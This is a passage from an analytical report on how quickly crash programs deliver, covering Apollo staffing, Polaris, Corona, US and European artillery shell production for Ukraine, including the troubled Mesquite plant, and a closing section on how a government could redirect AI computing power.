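| Year | Appropriation for the fiscal year ($ millions) | Total workforce | Scientists and engineers |
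|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | – | – |
| 1960 | 524 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
| 1961 | 964 | 75,000 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 248,300 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 4,968 | 309,100 | 79,300 |
| 1968 | 4,589 | 246,200 | 65,100 |

The budget and the total workforce peaked in 1965, about four years after Kennedy's speech and four years before the landing. The number of scientists and engineers peaked a year later. By June 1968, before any Apollo crew had flown, the workforce had fallen 40 percent from its peak. Most of the labor had gone into designing and building equipment, and NASA needed far fewer people to test and fly it.

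From mid-1961 to mid-1964 the workforce grew fivefold, doubling about every 15 months. The number of scientists and engineers doubled about every 17 months. Construction also came early, averaging 17 percent of appropriations through fiscal 1964 and about 2 percent over the next four years.

Contractors accounted for nearly all the growth in NASA's workforce. Between 1961 and 1965 the agency's own staff roughly doubled, from 17,500 to 34,300, while contractor employees rose from 57,500 to 376,700. NASA avoided recruiting hundreds of thousands of people itself, but it had to learn to supervise companies on a scale its predecessor had never attempted. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes this reliance on contractors as an early and deliberate decision. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* reports that NASA's purchasing transactions rose from roughly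 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965, and puts the cost of developing the Saturn rockets at $9.3 billion.

### Did the Education Act supply Apollo's engineers?

The National Defense Education Act offered loans to college students and fellowships to graduate students. It also gave states money to improve the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages, as Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* explains. Brookings' *Investing in the Best and Brightest* credits the Act's fellowships, National Science Foundation fellowships and higher research spending with drawing many young Americans into science and engineering. Most of these students finished their studies too late to help build Apollo.

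The National Defense Education Act authorized 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. The first fellows began in 1959. If they took five or six years to earn a doctorate, they finished in 1964 or 1965, seven or eight years after Sputnik. By June 1964, NASA and its contractors already employed 89 percent of their peak number of scientists and engineers.

The Act also funded too few fellowships to meet NASA's demand. NASA and its contractors added 67,700 scientists and engineers between mid-1961 and mid-1965, whereas the Act provided at most 5,500 fellowships in its first four years, some of them outside science. Even all the country's new doctorates would not have been enough. The National Academies' *Reshaping the Graduate Education of Scientists and Engineers* (1995) reports that the number awarded each year in science and engineering tripled between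 1958 and 1968, to about 18,000. If growth was steady, the total from 1962 through 1965 was roughly 45,000 to 50,000, and universities, industry and the military wanted these people too.

Most of Apollo's engineers must therefore have trained before the Act could affect them, much as the wartime laboratories relied on people who were already trained. About 60,000 of the 67,700 worked for contractors. The largest contractors were aircraft and missile companies, so many engineers could move to Apollo from another project without changing employers.

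The Act's loans could have helped sooner than its fellowships. A student who borrowed money to start college in 1959 could graduate in 1963 and join a contractor as a junior engineer while hiring was still rapid. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) studied four of the Act's main provisions, including the loans and fellowships, and concluded that these contributed to "general upward trends". They also found that the Act helped students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college. These long-term benefits are plausible, but many of the new scientists finished their training after Apollo needed them. When annual doctorates reached 18,000 in 1968, NASA and its contractors employed 29 percent fewer scientists and engineers than two years earlier.

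### Polaris and Corona

Two military crash programs from the same period reached their goals in less than half the time Apollo took. Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could fire from underwater, became a separate Navy program in late 1956 under the Special Projects Office. The Navy had set up this office in 1955, and according to Richard J. Barber Associates, it was meant to avoid bureaucratic delays. After Sputnik, the government accelerated the program, and the Navy moved up the target date for the first submarine from 1963 to 1960.

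The Navy met this deadline by accepting a shorter range for its first missile and adapting a submarine already under construction. The missile had a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500, and the longer range was left to a later version. Builders inserted a new section for 16 missiles into an attack submarine, which became the *George Washington*. It fired its first missiles from underwater in July 1960 and left on patrol that November, 37 months after Sputnik and almost four years after the program began.

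Eisenhower approved Corona, a satellite to photograph the Soviet Union, in February 1958. The Air Force and CIA developed it, using a public scientific program called Discoverer as cover. The satellite had to drop its exposed film in a capsule, which an aircraft would catch by its parachute. From February 1959 to June 1960 the program launched a Discoverer about every six weeks, but none of the first 12 brought back a capsule. Rockets fell short of orbit, cameras failed in the cold and vacuum, and capsules went off course.

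Corona's thirteenth flight returned a capsule without film in August 1960. The fourteenth returned the first photographs a week later, 30 months after Eisenhower approved the program, and it photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Corona's engineers could learn from failures so quickly because the flights had no crew and another rocket was usually only weeks away. The program also needed only one good flight to be useful, whereas Apollo had to bring its astronauts home every time.

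## Artillery shells for Ukraine, 2022–2026

Artillery shells are much simpler than satellites, and armies have fired 155 mm shells for about a century. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 of them a month. White (2026), in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*, puts Ukraine's use of American shells at about 8,000 a day, so a month of production would have lasted less than two days. The US Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in March 2026, 49 months after the invasion, it was making 36,000 a month.

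The United States sent Ukraine more than 3 million shells (Vandiver 2026). Even if American factories had made 40,000 a month from the day of the invasion, they would have produced fewer than 2 million by March 2026. Many of these shells must therefore have come from existing stocks or foreign suppliers.

### Making a shell

Most shells pass through at least two factories. At an Army plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, workers cut 2,000-pound steel bars into pieces, and presses forge the hot steel into tubes. Workers then let the tubes cool, machine them, press on the nose, harden the steel with heat and machine the body to its exact dimensions, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton AAP Manufactures Projectiles to Enhance Munitions Readiness*.

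A loading plant then fills the body with an explosive, mainly TNT. According to the Associated Press, the Iowa plant that fills Scranton's shells also fits the fuzes. The gun needs a separate propelling charge to fire the shell. *JPEO A&A and industry open new 155mm production facility in Illinois* (Dawoud, 2024) reports the opening of a new plant for these charges.

An army can fire only as many shells as it has complete sets of parts:

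complete rounds = min(bodies, fillings, fuzes, propelling charges).

A larger loading plant does not raise shell output if the forges cannot supply more bodies. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (report DOWIG-2026-095, July 9, 2026) concludes that production of metal bodies is "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month, as quoted in Army Times (2026).

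### Output against the targets

According to Defense Daily, the Army aimed early on to produce 85,000 shells a month by 2028. By early 2024, it wanted to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025 and had set two intermediate targets, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

| Date | Target (shells a month) | Reported output (shells a month) |
|---|---|---|
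| Early 2022 | – | 14,000 |
| 2023 | – | More than 28,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | About 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | About 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | – |
| March 2026 | – | 36,000 |

The 2023 figure comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. Output then stopped growing. In July 2025, the Army was still making the 40,000 shells a month it had announced nearly a year earlier (Minadeo, 2025, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*).

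Officials kept underestimating the delay. In September 2024 Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, told reporters that any delays amounted to weeks. In June 2025 Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programs, told Defense One (2025) that several investments were coming online "a little later than we had hoped", and the outlet expected the Army to miss its target date by only a few months. By July the Army had moved that date to mid-2026. An Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

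The apparent fall from 40,000 to 36,000 may be partly due to a difference in what was counted. The inspectors' figures for individual plants add up to 46,000 bodies a month, 10,000 more than their figure for complete rounds. The two Pennsylvania sites, Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, together made 36,000 bodies, the same total that the Associated Press had reported for them earlier in the expansion. The 36,000 figure for complete rounds may therefore leave out bodies from Canada. The match could also be a coincidence, with 10,000 bodies a month waiting for explosives or going elsewhere. In that case, loading limited production in March 2026, contrary to the inspectors' conclusion.

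Army statements add to the confusion by sometimes giving capacity instead of output. Breaking Defense's *Army official 'not happy' as Mesquite facility's 155mm production lags* (2026) reported that Bush's successor, Brent Ingraham, told Congress in February 2026 that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month. This may have been a maximum the plants were not reaching. The latest known rate is from July 2026, when Altair's *Amerykańska produkcja amunicji mniejsza niż planowano* (2026) reported that output was still close to 36,000 a month.

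### Four plants for shell bodies

The table shows planned and actual monthly production of shell bodies, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*.

| Plant | Planned | March 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
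| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 | 55,000 |

General Dynamics, one of the largest US defense companies, runs all of these except Ingersoll. Scranton fell behind because of problems upgrading its equipment. An older project there had aimed to raise capacity from 12,000 to 15,000 a month. By March 2026 the plant was producing only 15,000 a month, even though it was in the middle of a $400 million modernization.

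Without Mesquite, the Army expected the other three plants to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 by September 2026. Scranton would have had to more than double its output in six months. To reach 100,000, the Army plans to add 20,000 from a smaller version of the Mesquite factory and 9,000 from new suppliers that it expects to be ready by December 2028, 38 months after the original deadline.

The Army's plans for loading shells are further ahead. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* gives a planned rate of 50,000 a month for a new plant in Camden, Arkansas. Another plant, in Kansas, will add 12,000. With a modernized plant in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. It will not have enough shell bodies to pass its target of 100,000 a month by then unless the forges catch up, although some news reports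 present December 2027 as the date when it will do so.

### The Mesquite factory

In the fall of 2022, General Dynamics was the only company making 155 mm shell bodies in the United States. It could have met the new demand by copying the forging presses at Scranton. Instead, it proposed a production line from Repkon, a Turkish firm that had never held a Pentagon contract, according to ProPublica, whose reporters interviewed 36 people who work or used to work for the company or the government.

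Repkon's process included flow-forming, in which a machine spins the steel while squeezing and rolling it into shape. The equipment could in principle make shells of several sizes, but its main attraction was that a line was already available, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy conventional machines piece by piece. A similar wait for machine tools had delayed factories in 1940–1942.

Repkon had designed the line for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses a different steel. Repkon said other countries were making M107s on its machines, but it would not let the Americans inspect those lines, citing its customers' privacy. The Army approved the project without first requiring General Dynamics to show that the whole process could make an acceptable M795, and it ordered three lines instead of the one General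 Dynamics had offered.

| Event | Date | Months after first award |
|---|---|---|
| Army awards the first contract | November 2022 | 0 |
| Army sends its first letter about the schedule | June 2023 | 7 |
| Company misses a scheduled first-article test | April 2024 | 17 |
| Factory holds its opening ceremony | May 2024 | 18 |
| Company misses the deadline for the first line | November 2024 | 24 |
| Company misses the deadline for the second line | April 2025 | 29 |
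| Army warns that it may end the contract | June 2025 | 31 |
| Army issues a stop-work order | August 2025 | 33 |
| Factory has still made no acceptable shell body | March 2026 | 40 |
| Army lifts the stop-work order | April 2026 | 41 |

Former workers told ProPublica that robots caught fire, the flow-forming machine often cracked the steel, and the presses misshaped nearly every shell. In July 2024 the company's chief executive told investors that the first line was running and producing as expected, but six former workers said it was not making any usable shells.

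White reports that the Army's stop-work order halted the whole plant, while ProPublica says that work continued on one of the three lines. The order was for 90 days, but the Army extended it twice while it negotiated with the company. In December 2025 the government paid General Dynamics another $26.3 million for the second and third lines, neither of which had made a usable shell. The inspectors put the Army's spending on the factory at $469 million, but the Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million.

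According to the inspectors, General Dynamics maintains that it "met or exceeded requirements". A company spokesman said ProPublica's account mischaracterized events, but did not identify specific errors when the reporters asked. Firat Gezen, who led the company's ammunition business when it proposed the factory, defended the Turkish equipment as "the fastest option available".

The Army accepted most of the inspectors' findings but disagreed about the award. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the responses. The Army's ammunition office called Mesquite a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity" and promised a plan to fix it. Army Contracting Command replied that senior officials had approved an award without competition and that nobody had raised concerns with it at the time. Officials at Scranton told the inspectors that General Dynamics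 had been slow to respond to problems and maintain equipment there, and that the Army should have let other firms compete. The Army told ProPublica that testing could not begin until the machinery was fully installed, and that it would recover money through discounts on future orders.

*General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (Bloomberg Government, June 2026) reported that General Dynamics would end its partnership with Repkon and pay for a new attempt to get the plant running. The company is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with conventional machines like Scranton's and expects to start production in 2027, more than four years after the first award. The inspectors noted that the Army had not explained how the factory would reach its new target of 20,000 shell bodies a month.

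### Europe's million shells

In March 2023, EU member states promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within 12 months. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said in January 2024 that they would deliver about 524,000 by the March deadline. They reached one million around the end of 2024.

The pledge is an imperfect measure of factory growth because it included shells from existing stocks. Borrell said in November 2023 that European manufacturers were exporting about 40 percent of their production outside the EU. Governments might have gained more in the first year by redirecting some of those shells than by paying for new plants.

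Explosives were scarce as well. Europe relied heavily on a single TNT maker, Nitro-Chem in Poland, which also sold to the United States. The United States had not built a TNT plant in decades. According to Defense and Munitions, the Army awarded a $435 million contract for one in Kentucky to REPKON USA in November 2024, 33 months after the invasion. The firm has since changed its name. In a May 2026 notice on Govly (2026), the Army sought more companies to load shells but required them to supply their own TNT. If the forges catch up, explosives could become the next bottleneck.

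Germany's Rheinmetall had more success with a new factory than General Dynamics did. It began building the plant at an existing site in Unterlüss in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, in August 2025. Rheinmetall planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027, or about 29,000 a month. In September 2026, UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026) reported that the plant had made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in less than a year.

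Rheinmetall may abandon its planned shell factory in Ukraine after more than two and a half years without producing a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026). New capacity is also expensive. A joint venture in Bulgaria will cost about €1 billion and make only around 100,000 shells a year, though it will also produce propellant and charges.

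On November 27, 2026, Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan* (2026) reported that Rheinmetall had lowered its overall plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million. The same day, the company cut its forecast for 2030 sales from about €50 billion to €33–37 billion, according to Morningstar's *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026). Morningstar links the lower forecast to a canceled German frigate order and a delayed combat vehicle program, while EconoTimes' *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Sales Guidance to €33 Billion–€37 Billion* (2026) also mentions late ammunition deliveries.

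The company's announcement supports the report of a general cutback, but the specific shell figures come from Großwald and are less certain. In August, Rheinmetall (2026) had said it was still expanding its ammunition capacity and reported that weapon and ammunition sales had risen 33 percent in the first half of the year. This is compatible with a cutback, since a company can keep adding capacity while planning to add less than before. Even the lower plan would be about 83,000 shells a month, more than twice US output in March 2026.

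### Why the expansion fell short

Funding came slowly at first. Congress passed its first Ukraine spending bill in March 2022, but the Mesquite award came eight months later. Dallas Innovates' *The Last Word* reports that the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, complained about temporary budgets and interruptions in funding. Such delays could explain a late start, but not why the Mesquite factory, under contract since 2022, had made nothing by 2026. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production by September 2025.

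Uncertain demand may be a bigger problem in Europe. 24 Канал's *У Rheinmetall назрівають проблеми* (July 2026) reported that Germany planned to cut ammunition spending in 2027. Like the American toolmakers of 1940, shell makers have little reason to expand if their main customer may soon stop buying.

The Army also started with few suppliers. GAO's *Industrial Base* found in 1995 that the Army had shrunk its shell industry as its needs and budget fell. By early 2022, according to Breaking Defense (2025), output was just enough for the Army and Marine Corps' typical training use. The Army had tried to reduce its dependence on General Dynamics by contracting with a small Pennsylvania company, but General Dynamics bought that company in 2020. This left the Army in a weak position when Mesquite failed. A former Army official told ProPublica that ending the contract for poor performance would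 have meant years in court.

Peacetime contracting rules are a weaker explanation, because Congress relaxed them in December 2022. For work related to Ukraine, the Army could then skip competition and let companies start before agreeing on final terms. A month earlier, it had awarded the first Mesquite contract without competition, as an order under an existing contract for Scranton. ProPublica suggests that the normal rules might have exposed the project's flaws. They might also have delayed the award by months and still led the Army to General Dynamics, given the company's experience.

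Construction could also start slowly after a quick contract. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) describes a contract for a new loading complex in Iowa, awarded in August 2025 under the relaxed rules. The Army broke ground 11 months later, whereas builders had started preparing the site of the Detroit tank arsenal within a month of the contract in 1940. The Iowa contract covered design as well as construction, so some of the wait was probably for engineering work.

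Technical problems account for most of the shortfall. Of the 55,000 missing shell bodies, 30,000 are due to unproven equipment at Mesquite and 20,000 to trouble with upgrades at Scranton. Such problems also occur outside rushed wartime contracts. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that another contractor had delivered only 1.5 percent of the tank shells scheduled for 2021 to 2026.

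The Army had reason to accept some technical risk when Ukraine was short of shells, but it bought three copies of one untested Turkish production line, all with the same weakness. The Manhattan Project had reduced its risk by pursuing different methods at once. If the Army had ordered one Turkish line and two conventional ones, and the conventional ones had worked, it would have lost 10,000 shell bodies a month instead of 30,000.

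## Comparing lead times across crash programs

The table below measures each program's lead time from the decision to start it, where one decision stands out, and otherwise from a contract, the start of work or, for shells, the first spending bill. The first result is when the product first left the factory or worked as intended. For shells, which factories were already making, it is a doubling of output.

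| Program | Start event | First result | Months | Target or peak rate | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | Permission to prepare a launch, November 1957 | Satellite in orbit | 3 | – | Stored rockets |
| Operation Warp Speed | Announcement, May 2020 | First vaccine authorized | 7 | A third of the 200 million contracted doses after 8 months | Vaccine platforms |
| Detroit tank arsenal | Contract, August 1940 | First tanks | 8 | Peak after 28 months | Blueprints of an older tank |
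| Willow Run | Groundbreaking, April 1941 | First bomber | 17 | Peak after about 36 months | Existing bomber design |
| Radar for hunting submarines | MIT agrees to host the laboratory, October 1940 | First combat patrols | 18 | – | British magnetron |
| US 155 mm shells | First Ukraine spending bill, March 2022 | Output doubled | 19 | Target not reached after 52 months | Working plants, old design |
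| Proximity fuze | Research begins, summer 1940 | First aircraft shot down | 29 | Large deliveries after 46 months | Information from Britain |
| Corona | Approval, February 1958 | First photographs | 30 | – | Military rocket |
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt tells Bush to press ahead, October 1941 | Trinity test | 45 | – | British bomb plan, uranium ore |
| Polaris | Separate Navy program, late 1956 | First patrol | About 47 | – | Submarine under construction |
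| Apollo | Kennedy's speech, May 1961 | Moon landing | 98 | – | F-1 engine, Saturn I |

The median is 19 months. The table excludes total US munitions output because that total includes tanks and bombers.

Starting the count at a different point would change the lead times more than the programs' order. Counted from the warning, the Manhattan Project took 71 months, Apollo about 141, and Explorer 1 four. Explorer 1 would still be the fastest program in the table and Apollo the slowest.

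### Doubling times

Lead times to a first result leave out how fast output grew afterward. For that, the formula from the invented radio factory can be turned around:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(final output ÷ initial output).

According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. That is 6.7 doublings in 60 months, or about one every 9 months. US shell output rose from 14,000 a month to 36,000 in 49 months, which is less than one and a half doublings, or about one every 36 months. Aircraft production seems to have doubled four times as fast, but both rates depend on the dates and figures chosen.

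| Series | Period | Initial output | Final output | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per year | 1939–1944 | 921 | 96,318 | 9 |
| Aircraft per year, higher 1939 figure | 1939–1944 | 2,141 | 96,318 | 11 |
| Aircraft per month | February 1940–March 1944 | 258 | 9,086 | 9.5 |
| Shells per month | February 2022–October 2023 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 20 |
| Shells per month | February 2022–October 2024 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 21 |
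| Shells per month | February 2022–March 2026 | 14,000 | 36,000 | 36 |

The figure of 921 aircraft is probably too low for total production. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) lists 143 military aircraft for January 1939, and at that rate the industry would have passed 921 in July. Much of the industry's early output went abroad, so the 921 may include only aircraft for US forces.

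The monthly aircraft figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical record of the Army Air Forces, and cover the same number of months as the full shell series. Monthly output doubled about every 8 months during 1941, every 10 during 1942 and every 18 during 1943, then fell in 1944. By *The Production Record*'s figures, military aircraft output from 1940 to 1944 doubled every 12 months by number but roughly every 9 by weight, because the aircraft got bigger.

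The doubling time for shell production is the most sensitive to the choice of end date. In late 2024, when output had reached 40,000 shells a month according to Breaking Defense, an analyst would have calculated a doubling time of 21 months and might have expected about 70,000 a month by March 2026. Actual output was only half that. Breaking Defense (2026) gives a figure of 56,000 a month, which would shorten the doubling time to 24 months, but that figure was probably capacity rather than output.

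Plans predicted output less accurately than past growth did. In early 2024, the Army expected to increase production from 28,000 shells a month in October 2023 to about 60,000 a month in October 2024, according to Defense One's *Army aims to double 155mm shell production by October* (2024). That implied a doubling time of 11 months, close to that of wartime aircraft production. The actual doubling time over that year was 23 months.

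Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, objected to any comparison with the Second World War because the United States was not at war with Russia, Task & Purpose's *Army ramping up production of 155mm artillery shells next year* reported. This is a fair objection to blaming the Army for the whole gap, since it could not shut down the car industry to free workers and steel. But the gap remains when shells are compared with wartime ammunition instead of aircraft. The War Production Board's figures for ammunition rose from $0.5 billion in 1941 to $5.8 billion in 1943, doubling about every seven months.

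### Epoch AI's study of demand shocks

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for cases where a sudden shock forced factories to make more of a complex product. For each case, they compared the yearly growth multiplier before and after the shock, where a multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

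| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after the shock (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
| World production of FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |
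| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |

They conclude that shocks raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range fits four of the six rows, so they apparently excluded rubber, the fastest, and drones, the slowest. For an industry that was not previously growing, the range implies a doubling time of 11 to 25 months. American shell production was within this range until 2024 but not afterward.

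Denain and Rivière say that production of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, grew from the output of artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. The 32 percent annual growth in the drone row is hard to reconcile with that increase, unless the figure also includes civilian drones that factories were already making in large numbers.

Denain and Rivière estimated in two ways how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. Applying the range of growth rates from past shocks to a shock at the end of 2027 gave 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Counting the factories and parts needed gave a plausible range of 5 to 10 million. The second estimate was lower partly because new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, and partly because precision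 gears are scarce. Historical growth rates can therefore be too optimistic for a product with a scarce component. The choice of cases may also bias the historical range upward, because a shock that failed to raise production would not have been included.

### Programs that failed

The lead times in the first table have a similar bias. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and politicians who want a crash program rarely compare it to one that Congress canceled. A list of famous programs therefore overstates the success rate and understates the lead times of all programs that began with similar hopes.

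In 1946 the US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that would stay in the air for very long periods by using a reactor to heat the air in its engines. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), critics including Oppenheimer thought the science was far too primitive for the proposed schedule and wanted research on heat-resistant materials first. In 1948 experts at MIT predicted that the aircraft would take at least $1 billion and 15 years, and warned that guided missiles might make it obsolete by then.

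The U.S. nuclear aircraft program lasted 15 years and cost $1.04 billion, but GAO found that it had neither built a prototype nor flown an aircraft on nuclear power. Engineers had run turbojets on reactor heat on the ground. The program's purpose had shifted repeatedly between doing research and urgently building a weapon. In 1952 the Air Force was aiming for a first flight in 1956, but the secretary of defense canceled the test aircraft a year later, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The Defense Department once took more than two years to make a decision that the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and about $17 million of new facilities were barely used or not used at all.

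GAO blamed unstable objectives for much of the waste, but it did not examine whether each change was justified. Some probably were, since the case for a nuclear bomber weakened as missiles improved. The commission argued that the research on materials and radiation shielding helped the space program. Stable objectives would have saved money, but they could not alone have solved the technical problems, and they might have produced an aircraft the Air Force no longer needed.

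Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after a second oil crisis, to support large fuel projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) attributes its end to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Wartime programs can also lose their purpose, but the threat behind them seldom eases during the war the way energy prices did in the 1980s.

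These two failures have no lead time to a first result, so no average can include them. A median can, if "never" counts as longer than any number of months. Adding these two programs raises the median from 19 months to 29. If half of all programs failed, the lead times of the successful ones would be a poor guide to a new program's prospects.

Leaving out unfinished programs also makes average lead times look too short. The Mesquite factory, for example, had made no usable shell bodies 40 months after its first contract, so its lead time is at least 40 months. A better average would need a list of crash programs compiled from the decisions to start them, regardless of outcome.

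### An earlier comparison

The Congressional Research Service made its comparison after some policymakers called for a Manhattan Project for energy. It looked at funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology.

In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years, Apollo $98 billion over 14 years, and federal energy research $118 billion over 35 years. Energy research averaged $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, as much as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. But at its peak, energy research took only 0.1 percent of GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for each of the other two programs.

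The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on goals and customers. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, Apollo had to land people on the Moon, and the government was the customer for both. Energy research was supposed to make energy more diverse, cleaner and commercially viable, and private buyers would decide whether to use the results. A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project" had the same difficulty, with seven goals ranging from efficient buildings to nuclear fusion. The House rejected it as an amendment by 256 votes to 172.

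This explanation is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it. The two successes differed from energy research in their goal, their customer, the kind of threat they responded to and their share of the economy, and any of these differences could account for the result. The study also compared the programs' success rather than their speed.

### Which features go with short lead times?

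Five features might make a program fast: a head start, idle capacity, a proven design, one clear goal and unlimited money. Eleven programs are too few to measure the effect of each feature, since five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. The programs are also not independent, because five drew on the same wartime economy and four on the same missile industry. A single case can still disprove a claim that a feature is always necessary or always enough.

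A head start is the factor most consistently linked to a short lead time. Explorer 1 and Warp Speed, the two fastest programs, both relied on years of earlier work. Part of the link arises because lead time excludes work done before the start event. The Detroit tank arsenal shows that a large head start is not always necessary, although Chrysler did bring an experienced engineering staff. An apparent head start can also be misleading, as the Army found when it accepted Mesquite's untested production line because the equipment was already available.

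A proven design does not guarantee a short lead time. The Mesquite factory ran into trouble because it was trying a new way to make a familiar shell, and Willow Run had similar trouble with an existing bomber. A program can also move quickly without a proven design, as Warp Speed did with mRNA vaccines, which no regulator had licensed before.

Idle capacity seems to matter more for scaling up production than for getting a first result. The wartime aircraft industry grew so much partly by drawing on unemployed workers and civilian firms. Vaccine makers in 2020 had little spare capacity. They produced a working vaccine quickly but delivered far fewer doses than promised. The shell program also began with little spare capacity, but peacetime limits on the government make it hard to tell how much this mattered.

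A single clear goal seems to affect whether a program finishes more than how quickly it does. The nuclear aircraft program and energy research lacked one, and neither finished. Explorer 1 and Apollo both had one, so it cannot explain why Explorer 1 was faster.

Most of the slow programs had plenty of money, as did the fast ones. *The Production Record* notes that a bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had only half its machine tools by then. That March, a War Department official said that Ford could double its daily output of one type of aircraft engine if it could get the aluminum. The government was already paying for most of the industry's expansion, but more money could not immediately produce tools and metal that other factories had not yet made.

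## How quickly a state could redirect AI computing power

AI chips and electrical transformers are as hard to get quickly today as machine tools were in 1942, so a government in a hurry would start with the computing power that companies already have. It could reassign chips already in use to its own work, pool several owners' data centers for one purpose, or build new capacity.

| Action | Start event | Result | Lead time |
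|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign running chips | Owner agrees to comply | Government work runs on them | Hours to weeks |
| Pool data centers for separate jobs | Owners agree to comply | One program directs all of them | Weeks to months |
| Pool data centers for one training run | Owners agree to comply | The run begins | Several months to a year |
| Build a large US data center | Project approval | First chips running | Typically about two years |

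The last row draws on finished and announced projects. The others are rough estimates, based on the technical steps and a few partial precedents.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Epoch AI finds that total computing power grew 1.8-fold a year in public clusters and 2.7-fold in private ones.

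The US government has spent much less on AI than private investors have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, while private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Most other states would have very little AI computing power to redirect. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI chip sites publicly known to be operating.

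Many different users share the owners' chips. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its compute among its AI researchers, its other services and outside cloud customers. A large part of the world's AI compute goes to users other than leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that wanted most of the country's chips would have to take them from ordinary businesses as well as from AI companies.

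### Reassigning running chips

Switching chips to new work mainly involves software. The owner pauses the current jobs and saves their progress. The new users get accounts, copy in their code and data, and test that everything runs. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 22 hours.

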